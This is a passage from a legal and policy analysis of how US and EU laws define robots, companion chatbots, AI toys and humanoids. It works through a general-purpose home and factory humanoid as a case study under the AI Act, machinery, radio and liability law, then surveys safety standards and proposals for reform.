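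The bill defines weapons more narrowly, as devices "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury to a person". A kitchen knife is designed for cooking, so someone who tapes one to a robot could argue that the robot carries no weapon. The bill separately bans using a robot to make criminal threats, but that ban applies only once the owner threatens somebody.

Another clause may reach too far, because it bans anyone from using a robotic device to "physically restrain" a person and the bill has no exception for care. A nursing home could break the law if its robot held a confused patient still to prevent a fall. The clause would also bar the police from using a robot to pin down a suspect.

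The Massachusetts bill exempts the US Department of Defense and the state's National Guard. Defence companies are exempt for robots covered by a Pentagon contract or a waiver from the state's attorney general, who may also grant waivers for education, entertainment and research into preventing weaponisation. Police may use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property, such as a door, when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They may not aim one at a person. The bill has no exception for killing a gunman with a robot, as Dallas police did in 2016 using explosives on a bomb-disposal robot.

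The third police exception, for testing and training, appears to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to the uses in items (ii) and (iii), but item (iii) is the training exception itself. Under a literal reading, police could use an armed robot to defuse a bomb but could not train for it. The drafters presumably meant items (i) and (ii).

The bill does not appear to have become law. BillTrack50's *MA H1978* (2025) records that it went to committee in February 2025 and lists no later step.

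### Companion chatbots and talking toys

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots. A companion chatbot must meet the state's common definition of AI, have a natural language interface and give "adaptive, human-like responses". It must also be able to meet a user's social needs, "including by" showing human-like traits and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and they have extra duties towards users they know to be minors.

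The word "including" leaves room for dispute. A talking bear that forgets every conversation can still be a companion chatbot if the word introduces examples, but not if it introduces requirements, because the bear cannot sustain a relationship.

The statute excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and video game bots that stick to the game. It also excludes some voice devices, if they meet all of these conditions:

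1. The product is a stand-alone consumer device that works as a speaker and voice command interface.
2. It acts as a voice-activated virtual assistant.
3. It does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.
4. It does not generate outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user".

A speaker that sets timers and reads the weather forecast meets all four conditions of the exclusion. If its maker adds a language model that remembers the owner's troubles and offers comfort, it fails the last two. The law firm ZwillGen concludes that the duties apply as long as a system can serve social or emotional needs. But a product that loses the exclusion is covered only if it also meets the main definition, so a speaker that makes a child cry with a sad story does not become a companion chatbot for that reason alone. A home robot with arms would probably not qualify for the exclusion,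 because it is much more than a speaker.

Until 1 January 2031, SB 867 bans anyone from making or selling in California a toy that includes a companion chatbot. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) defines a toy as a physical product that a company has designed, marketed or manufactured for children under 16 to play with. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026.

The toy definition changed while the bill was before the legislature. The first draft, in the California Senate's *Companion Chat Bots in Toys* (2025), covered products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for children of 12 or younger. According to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), legislators later raised the age limit to under 18 and then lowered it to under 16. They also replaced the manufacturer's intention with "designed, marketed, or manufactured". A company can no longer rely on a "not for children"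 label if its advertisements show eight-year-olds playing with the product.

SB 867 covers toy robots because of what they can say, so it does not cover one that uses a neural network only to walk, even if the robot traps a child's finger. A household robot for adults is not a toy, but SB 243 applies to it if its voice assistant is a companion chatbot.

The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the ban applies whatever safety measures a manufacturer takes. This criticism is fair, because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do and so treats a carefully tested toy the same as a carelessly made one. Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, responds in his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* that the state needs time to write proper safety rules, after researchers found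 AI toys discussing sexual topics and telling children where to find knives. The ban's expiry after four years makes its overreach easier to defend, but only if legislators use that time to write the rules.

New York followed on 24 November, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year ban that covers talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots. The ban starts after the holiday shopping season and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on chatbot toys* takes the term "AI companion" from an earlier state law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this definition, unlike California's, refers to keeping a user's history and starting conversations unprompted. A talking bear that doesn't remember its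 user therefore has a better chance of falling outside New York's ban than California's.

Companies that sell nationally face even more definitions. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws, nine of which take effect in 2027, and finds significant differences in the products the laws cover.

### Humanoid robots

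As of early December 2026, no state appears to have enacted a law that names humanoid robots. New York legislators introduced rival bills that summer to keep such robots from teaching.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10671* (2026) covers a physical robotic device if its maker designs or markets it to simulate human "appearance, expression, movement, voice, or social interaction" and it uses AI or machine learning to generate responses to users. Schools would have to adopt policies that forbid using such robots to teach, tutor or grade.

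The second bill, the New York State Assembly's *Human-led instruction and artificial intelligence in schools* (2026), covers programmable robotic devices "designed to physically resemble a human being" that can interact with students autonomously or semi-autonomously. It would bar schools from using them in an "instructional setting", except in cases such as robotics courses and scientific demonstrations.

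The two definitions give different results for machines that a school might buy:

| Machine | Senate bill | Assembly bill |
|---|---|---|
| A wheeled robot with a screen and a human voice, which tutors pupils using a language model | Covered | Probably not covered, because it does not look human |
| A robot with a human body that teaches by playing recorded phrases | Not covered, because AI does not generate its responses | Probably covered |
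| A talking humanoid that only cleans classrooms at night | Covered by the definition, but not banned from cleaning | Banned, unless cleaning counts as "maintenance" |

The Senate bill fits its purpose better, because pupils who learn from a machine are affected more by its output than by its shape. It also bans a kind of work, so it does not need a perfect definition of the machine. The Assembly bill partly makes up for its narrow definition with a separate rule that no AI system may be the primary instructor. That rule would cover the wheeled tutor if it replaced the teacher.

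The Senate bill went to the Rules Committee on 29 July, and an Assembly bill with the same title went to the Education Committee on 2 September. If the legislature does not pass the bills before its two-year session ends, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The federal government has meanwhile restricted foreign robots based only on their shape. On 28 July 2026, its communications agency added all new foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots to a list of equipment it considers a national security risk, which effectively banned imports of new Chinese models, according to Semafor's *US bans import of new Chinese robots* (2026). A foreign wheeled robot with the same cameras and software could escape the listing. The Foundation for American Innovation had identified this gap in the federal bills twelve days earlier.

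## One general-purpose humanoid robot under every definition

Most of these definitions depend on what a machine is for, so a robot that does whatever its owner asks is the hardest to classify. The US company 1X sells one of the first such robots, a humanoid called NEO.

*For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes NEO as 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm) tall, with a soft body, slow movements and a four-hour battery. It does chores such as unloading the dishwasher and watering plants, but still needs help. In a press release, 1X offers early access for $20,000, announces a subscription for $499 a month and promises that NEO can "generate and execute actions across countless scenarios" using the 1X World Model. A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change, which helps a robot choose its next movement.

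1X calls NEO "the home robot", but it also wants business customers. 1X and the investment firm EQT intend to place up to 10,000 of 1X's humanoids in EQT's portfolio companies between 2026 and 2030, according to The Robot Report. In 1X's *NEO Factory*, chief executive Bernt Børnich writes that the company is still expanding tests in its employees' homes. 1X planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Deliveries outside the United States should follow in 2027, according to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*.

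Suppose a company sells a robot like NEO in the EU and the United States from February 2027. The factory and home versions have the same body and software. A vision-language-action model controls the robot. The company adapted this model from another firm's general-purpose model and sends updates over the internet.

### Whether "any task" is a specific application

Both versions are almost certainly AI systems under the AI Act, because a trained neural network determines their movements. Occasional help from a remote operator would not change this, since the definition requires only some autonomy.

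The robot also has linked parts, moving joints and motors, so it meets three of the four conditions for machinery. The fourth condition is that its parts serve "a specific application", and a company that promises its robot can do any task has arguably not specified one.

The robot does not qualify as partly completed machinery, which carries lighter duties, even if the company calls it that. Partly completed machinery must be intended only to become part of machinery or other equipment, and this robot works by itself as soon as the customer switches it on. If a factory links it to a press so that the two work as a whole, the combination may be a new machine that somebody has to assess, but the robot was already complete when it arrived.

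The robot very likely meets the definition of machinery, unless an exclusion applies. A bolder argument is that it has no specific application and is therefore neither machinery nor partly completed machinery. That reading would absurdly cover a robot that only folds towels but not one that also carries boiling water. The company's own advertising also undermines the argument, because it promotes the robot for well-defined operations such as unloading a dishwasher. A machine designed for twenty such operations still has a specific application.

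The open-ended promise causes more trouble later, because a self-evolving machine must stay within its "defined task and movement space". Each update that adds a task could take the robot beyond the limits the company set before the sale.

### Balance and collision avoidance

Collision avoidance software is a safety component under the AI Act because its purpose is to prevent injuries. Balance software is meant to keep the robot walking, but it is also a safety component because its failure could make the robot fall on someone. The maker of a very light, soft robot could dispute this, but few makers could if their robot carried hot food.

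Makers of other machines can often avoid the consequence route by adding an independent device that cuts the power when something goes wrong. On a balancing robot, cutting the power could itself cause an accident. ISO says these robots need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

Neither function is a safety component under the Machinery Regulation, because nobody sells it separately from the robot. The relevant entry for the factory version is item 6 in Part A of Annex I, on embedded safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour". Learned collision avoidance is probably covered on the Commission's reading, which depends on whether the machine's reactions are predictable. The farm machinery industry's narrower reading excludes a model that the company freezes before each update. Advertising could weaken that defence. 1X titled a press release with the claim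 that NEO is "Starting to Learn On Its Own", and an inspector could cite such a claim against the manufacturer.

The company could instead buy conventional laser scanners, with rules written by engineers, to keep the factory robot away from people. Only balance and arm movements would then be learned. An inspector could argue that staying upright reduces the risk of crushing a worker and is therefore a safety function. The company could answer that balance is simply how the robot walks. If the company is right, no notified body has to examine the learned software, and the AI Act's assessment condition is not met either. The AI is then not high-risk, so the requirements the Commission must write for high-risk AI in machinery by August 2028 would not apply to it.

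### The home version as a household appliance

The Machinery Regulation excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" that fall under radio or low-voltage law. The home robot has Wi-Fi, so it falls under radio law, and the exclusion applies if the robot counts as a household appliance.

The Regulation does not define "household appliances". The European Commission's guide to the 2006 Machinery Directive, which used the same phrase, explains it as equipment for "housekeeping functions such as washing, cleaning, heating, cooling, cooking". Examples include dishwashers, vacuum cleaners, hair dryers and shavers. Electric gardening machines and power tools for repairs at home are not household appliances, so they remain machinery. "Domestic use" means use by private persons at home. Whether an appliance is intended for domestic use depends on the manufacturer's stated use, provided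 that the statement accurately reflects the foreseeable use, even if a company buys a household model or a family buys a commercial one.

A robot advertised only for housekeeping, such as laundry, dishes and tidying, is probably a household appliance. But owners may ask it to trim a hedge, drill a hole or help a grandparent out of bed. The guide does not discuss machines that can do both housekeeping and other work. Since the Court of Justice usually interprets exceptions narrowly, a robot advertised for "anything around the house" is more likely to be machinery.

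For the robot sold as a housekeeper, the consequences follow in four steps:

1. The robot falls outside the Machinery Regulation and under radio law.
2. Radio law lets the manufacturer assess the robot's safety itself, as the European Commission notes in its draft guidelines on high-risk AI.
3. Article 6(1c) of the AI Act disregards an outside check that concerns only the robot's use of the radio spectrum.
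4. The assessment condition fails, so the robot's collision avoidance is not high-risk under Article 6(1), even though it is a safety component.

The gap therefore exists, though confidence is high only for the last three steps and moderate for the first. A notified body would probably examine the factory robot's learned collision avoidance, but nobody outside the company would have to examine the same software in a home with a toddler. Factory workers also get training and have an employer with safety duties. Another odd result of the exclusion is that a motorised bed still counts as machinery, while a robot that makes beds may not.

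Other laws fill part of this gap. Radio law uses the safety objectives of the Low Voltage Directive, which requires protection against non-electrical dangers that experience has revealed. That wording suits a familiar appliance better than a new kind of robot. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer goods, but only for risks that more specific laws leave out, so it probably adds little. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties start in December 2027, requires connected products to resist attacks, but a robot can fail to detect a child without being attacked. The Product Liability Directive applies once the robot has hurt somebody.

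A new guide to the Machinery Regulation could settle what counts as a household appliance. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the new guide's first four chapters on 5 November 2026. They cover protection against corruption of software and data, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines, but not the Regulation's scope. The drafters had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions or finished the one on autonomous mobile machines.

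### The remaining European tests

The firm that trained the original model keeps its duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. The adapted model is probably not general-purpose because it outputs only movements, and the robot maker is unlikely to have used enough compute to become the provider of a modified model. A world model that generates video from a written instruction could be different, because it meets the output half of the Commission's test and its training compute then matters.

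Under the Commission's draft, a robot advertised for any job could also be classed as high-risk for a sensitive use, such as ranking workers, unless the company consistently excludes such uses.

The home version may face stricter rules than the factory version in one respect. If the home robot's AI is not high-risk under Article 6(1), the limits in Article 2(2) do not affect it, so the AI Act's bans apply in full, as does the Act's duty to tell people they are talking to an AI system. It is unclear whether that duty applies to a factory robot whose voice assistant and safety system are one AI system.

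Both versions of the robot and their software updates are products under the Product Liability Directive. An injured worker or homeowner can claim compensation. This classification is the most certain of all, because the definition of a product does not depend on the robot's purpose.

### The American tests

Texas law treats the robot as an AI system but gives its maker almost no duties. Colorado's law on automated decisions does not cover the robot's movements, though it would cover the factory version if its output affected who got a job. California's common definition of AI includes the robot, and the state's frontier law matters only if training the original model took more than 10²⁶ operations. The home version could count as a companion chatbot if its voice assistant comforts a lonely owner. The ban on talking toys applies only if the company designs, markets or manufactures the robot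 for children to play with.

Laws on particular machines mostly don't cover a general-purpose humanoid. Virginia's sidewalk law covers devices meant primarily to carry property, and the Massachusetts bill would apply only if somebody armed the robot. The federal restriction on humanoids depends on where the manufacturer makes them, so it should not stop sales of a robot built in California, as NEO is.

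### The verdicts beside three familiar machines

For comparison, the fixed-program arm has a gripper and repeats a recorded motion. The vacuum cleaner is a household model with Wi-Fi and a camera system that learned to recognise obstacles. The chatbot runs on a large language model.

| Test | Factory humanoid | Home humanoid, sold for housekeeping | Fixed-program arm | Robot vacuum | Chatbot | Confidence about the humanoid |
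|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system (EU) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | High |
| Machinery | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No | No | High for the factory, moderate for the home |
| Contains an AI Act safety component | Yes | Yes | No | Only if its AI protects people or could endanger them | No | High |
| Needs a notified body for learned safety functions | Probably | Probably not | No | No | No | Moderate |
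| High-risk through product law | Probably, but most AI Act duties do not apply | Probably not | No | No | No | Moderate |
| High-risk through a sensitive use | Depends on the stated purpose | Depends on the stated purpose | No | No | Depends on the stated purpose | Moderate |
| Uses a general-purpose model | The original model is one, the adapted one probably not | Same as the factory version | No | No | Yes | Moderate |
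| Product (EU liability law) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| AI system (Texas) | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes | High |
| Automated decision-making (Colorado) | Only if it influences decisions such as hiring | Unlikely | No | No | Only if it influences decisions such as hiring | High |

The arm is treated the same everywhere because its maker decided in advance what it does. Whether the humanoid meets several of the definitions depends on its sales material, even if the machine itself stays the same.

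| Definition | Gap or overreach | Whether another law helps |
|---|---|---|
| Household appliance | Gap: no outside check on a home humanoid's learned collision avoidance | Partly: radio law requires safety, and liability law applies after an injury |
| Safety function in machinery law | Gap: learned balance may need no outside check | Partly: the manufacturer must still assess the risk of a fall |
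| General-purpose AI model | Gap: a company that supplies only a movement model may owe the robot maker no information | Not in safety law, so the robot maker needs a contract |
| Self-evolving behaviour | Overreach: a light vacuum cleaner for hotels may need a notified body if it learned to stop for hands | No, but the Commission's guide could narrow the phrase |
| Intended purpose | Overreach: "any job" can make a harmless robot high-risk | The maker can exclude sensitive uses |
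| Automated decision-making in Colorado | Gap: collisions are outside the definition | Partly: federal consumer and workplace safety law, and state liability law |

### Embodied AI as a policy problem

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a wider survey of the law, finds similar problems for AI systems that learn from and act in the physical world. It sorts their risks into physical, informational, economic and social ones, then compares these with US, EU and British policies for ordinary robots, driverless cars and software agents. Rules on physical harm and privacy are the most developed. For all three kinds of system, the survey finds a significant lack of rules on job losses, concentration of power and emotional attachment to robots.

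Perlo and colleagues identify three main gaps in safety policy:

- No suitable certification process exists for robots that can enter homes, shops and schools. Cars are easier because they usually stay on roads. Laboratories that now test materials and locks cannot realistically be expected to evaluate such robots, and it is unclear which regulator should be responsible.
- Few reliable tests of the robots' abilities and behaviour exist. Such tests should cover, for example, whether a robot trained in simulation behaves the same way in a real room, and whether an attacker can talk it into doing something dangerous.
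- Rules on monitoring after the sale are vague. The Machinery Regulation requires that people can correct a machine at all times, but it does not say who must watch the robot or whether a later software update is enough.

The humanoid supports their first point, and in one respect the situation is worse than they describe. They write that notified bodies test whether machines meet the Machinery Regulation, but manufacturers assess most machinery themselves, and a home humanoid may not legally count as machinery.

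Their criticism of the rules on records is less persuasive. They call it contradictory that the Machinery Regulation requires data on safety decisions to be kept for a year while the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A company that keeps both for a year complies with both laws. The July 2026 amendment has since removed most of the overlap for machinery, so the AI Act's rule on logs no longer applies to it directly.

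Perlo and colleagues also ask whether the original manufacturer remains at fault when a new model runs on old hardware. The EU's Product Liability Directive now largely answers this by keeping the manufacturer liable for defects in a new model that it supplies or authorises. The question is still open in much of the United States.

They consider the objection that making language models safe would solve most of the problem. They answer that a robot can cause harm in ways a chatbot cannot, for instance by malfunctioning during surgery. The same is true of the home humanoid, because a model that always speaks politely can still misjudge the weight of a pan.

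### Standards for robots that can fall over

There is still no published international safety standard for balancing robots in factories. According to the proposal to write one, on the website of the British manufacturing trade body MTA, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, the industrial robot standard does not deal with the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal care robots does not cover industrial sites.

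ISO 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots "with actively controlled stability", whether they balance on legs or wheels. The drafters left out the word "humanoid", which avoids the problem US legislators created by defining robots by their shape. A two-legged robot and a self-balancing wheeled robot can fall for the same reason, so the same rules should apply to both.

Work on ISO 25785-1 began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a robot parts supplier taking part in the work. ISO lists the document as a committee draft, an early stage at which national members comment. If the group keeps to its timeline, the standard will appear in about July 2028, just before the EU's new requirements for AI in machinery must apply. A project to adopt it as a European standard started in January 2026, according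 to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. The EU would also have to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal before it could give manufacturers a presumption of conformity.

The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover the home version or a humanoid that greets customers in a shop. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. A second part, on integrating the robots into workplaces, will follow separately.

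For the home, ISO is replacing its 2014 standard on personal care robots with one on service robots, which had reached the final draft stage. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports an objection from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, that the update covers hazards and risk assessment but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. ISO could add limits and test methods in later documents, but enforcement is up to governments because ISO cannot compel anyone to follow a standard.

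A separate draft, BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026), sets out safety requirements specific to household robots. A manufacturer could cite it as evidence that engineers regard home robots as household appliances, although a standard cannot determine what the Regulation means. ISO also has a working draft of safety requirements common to service and industrial robots, which could eventually help companies selling the same robot in both markets.

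Conventional machine safety may not fit humanoids either. At the European Commission's April 2026 expert meeting, France warned that ISO's revision of its general standard on machine safety conflicted with the Machinery Regulation. The draft would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical, but France reads the Regulation as requiring physical barriers against moving parts. The outcome matters to every humanoid maker because a robot meant to walk among people can't be fenced off.

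Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concerned physical safety, leaving standards writers with less research on cybersecurity, standards and social effects. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook dynamic stability, emotional influence and untrained users. All three matter more in a home than in a factory.

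China is moving faster and on a larger scale. Its industry ministry has proposed at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, in a draft open for comment until 23 September, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft defines humanoids as AI-driven devices that resemble people in shape and ability and can carry out complicated work on their own. A robot that relies on a remote operator for difficult chores might not qualify. That matters little if the definition only organises standards, but a safety law using it would leave out robots that can hit someone as hard as an autonomous one can.

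### Proposals to repair the definitions

The easiest fix is for the Commission to explain in its new guide that a robot able to do much more than housekeeping is not a household appliance. The home humanoid would then be machinery, and its learned collision avoidance would probably need assessment by a notified body. But the guide will not be binding. When the expert group discussed seat belts in April, national officials pointed out that courts would follow the legal text over the guide's interpretation. A manufacturer could also limit its advertising to housekeeping without changing the robot's abilities, so the guide would need to give weight to what the robot can foreseeably do, as the old one already does to some extent.

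Legislators could instead amend the exclusion so that it no longer covers appliances with learned safety functions. This would be binding, but a notified body would then have to assess even a small vacuum cleaner that stops for a child's hand. Applying the amendment only to machines above a set weight, speed or lifting force would exempt the vacuum cleaner. Some manufacturers would design robots to stay just under the threshold, but this is less of a problem than with training-compute thresholds, because a lighter and slower robot is less dangerous.

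Perlo and colleagues propose mandatory certification before a robot is used. Each robot would come with a "model card" describing its training, its safety test results and the settings it was designed for, and governments could forbid using the robot in other settings. Requirements would vary with risk, so a toy would undergo lighter tests than a driverless limousine. This would close the household gap, because certification would not depend on whether the robot counted as machinery or as an appliance.

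The main objection is that nobody can test a general-purpose robot on every task in every kitchen, and a company could describe its settings so broadly that the limit had no effect. Perlo and colleagues accept that exhaustive testing is unrealistic and expect developers to rely more on statistical evidence of safe behaviour. A regulator could require, for example, a low rate of dangerous errors across a large random sample of homes and chores. It would still have to decide what rate is acceptable, and a rare error might not appear in the sample.

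They also consider the argument that regulation is unnecessary because buyers will prefer safe robots. They doubt this because competition may push companies to sell their products before they are ready. Visitors and children in the house also did not choose the robot.

For liability, Perlo and colleagues suggest building on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes a designated company answerable while a car drives itself. A similar rule for robots would help an injured person who cannot tell whether the robot maker, the model supplier or a remote operator was at fault. But they note that the car rules build on existing motoring law, and no comparable law exists for home robots.

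Europe could also extend the list of machines that a notified body must check. The Commission has ordered a study of accident data that could support such a change, but the data mainly cover accidents at work. The contractor could not use the European Injury Database, which includes accidents outside work, because its structure was incompatible. Injuries from robots in homes may therefore be missing from the evidence used to decide which robots need an outside check.
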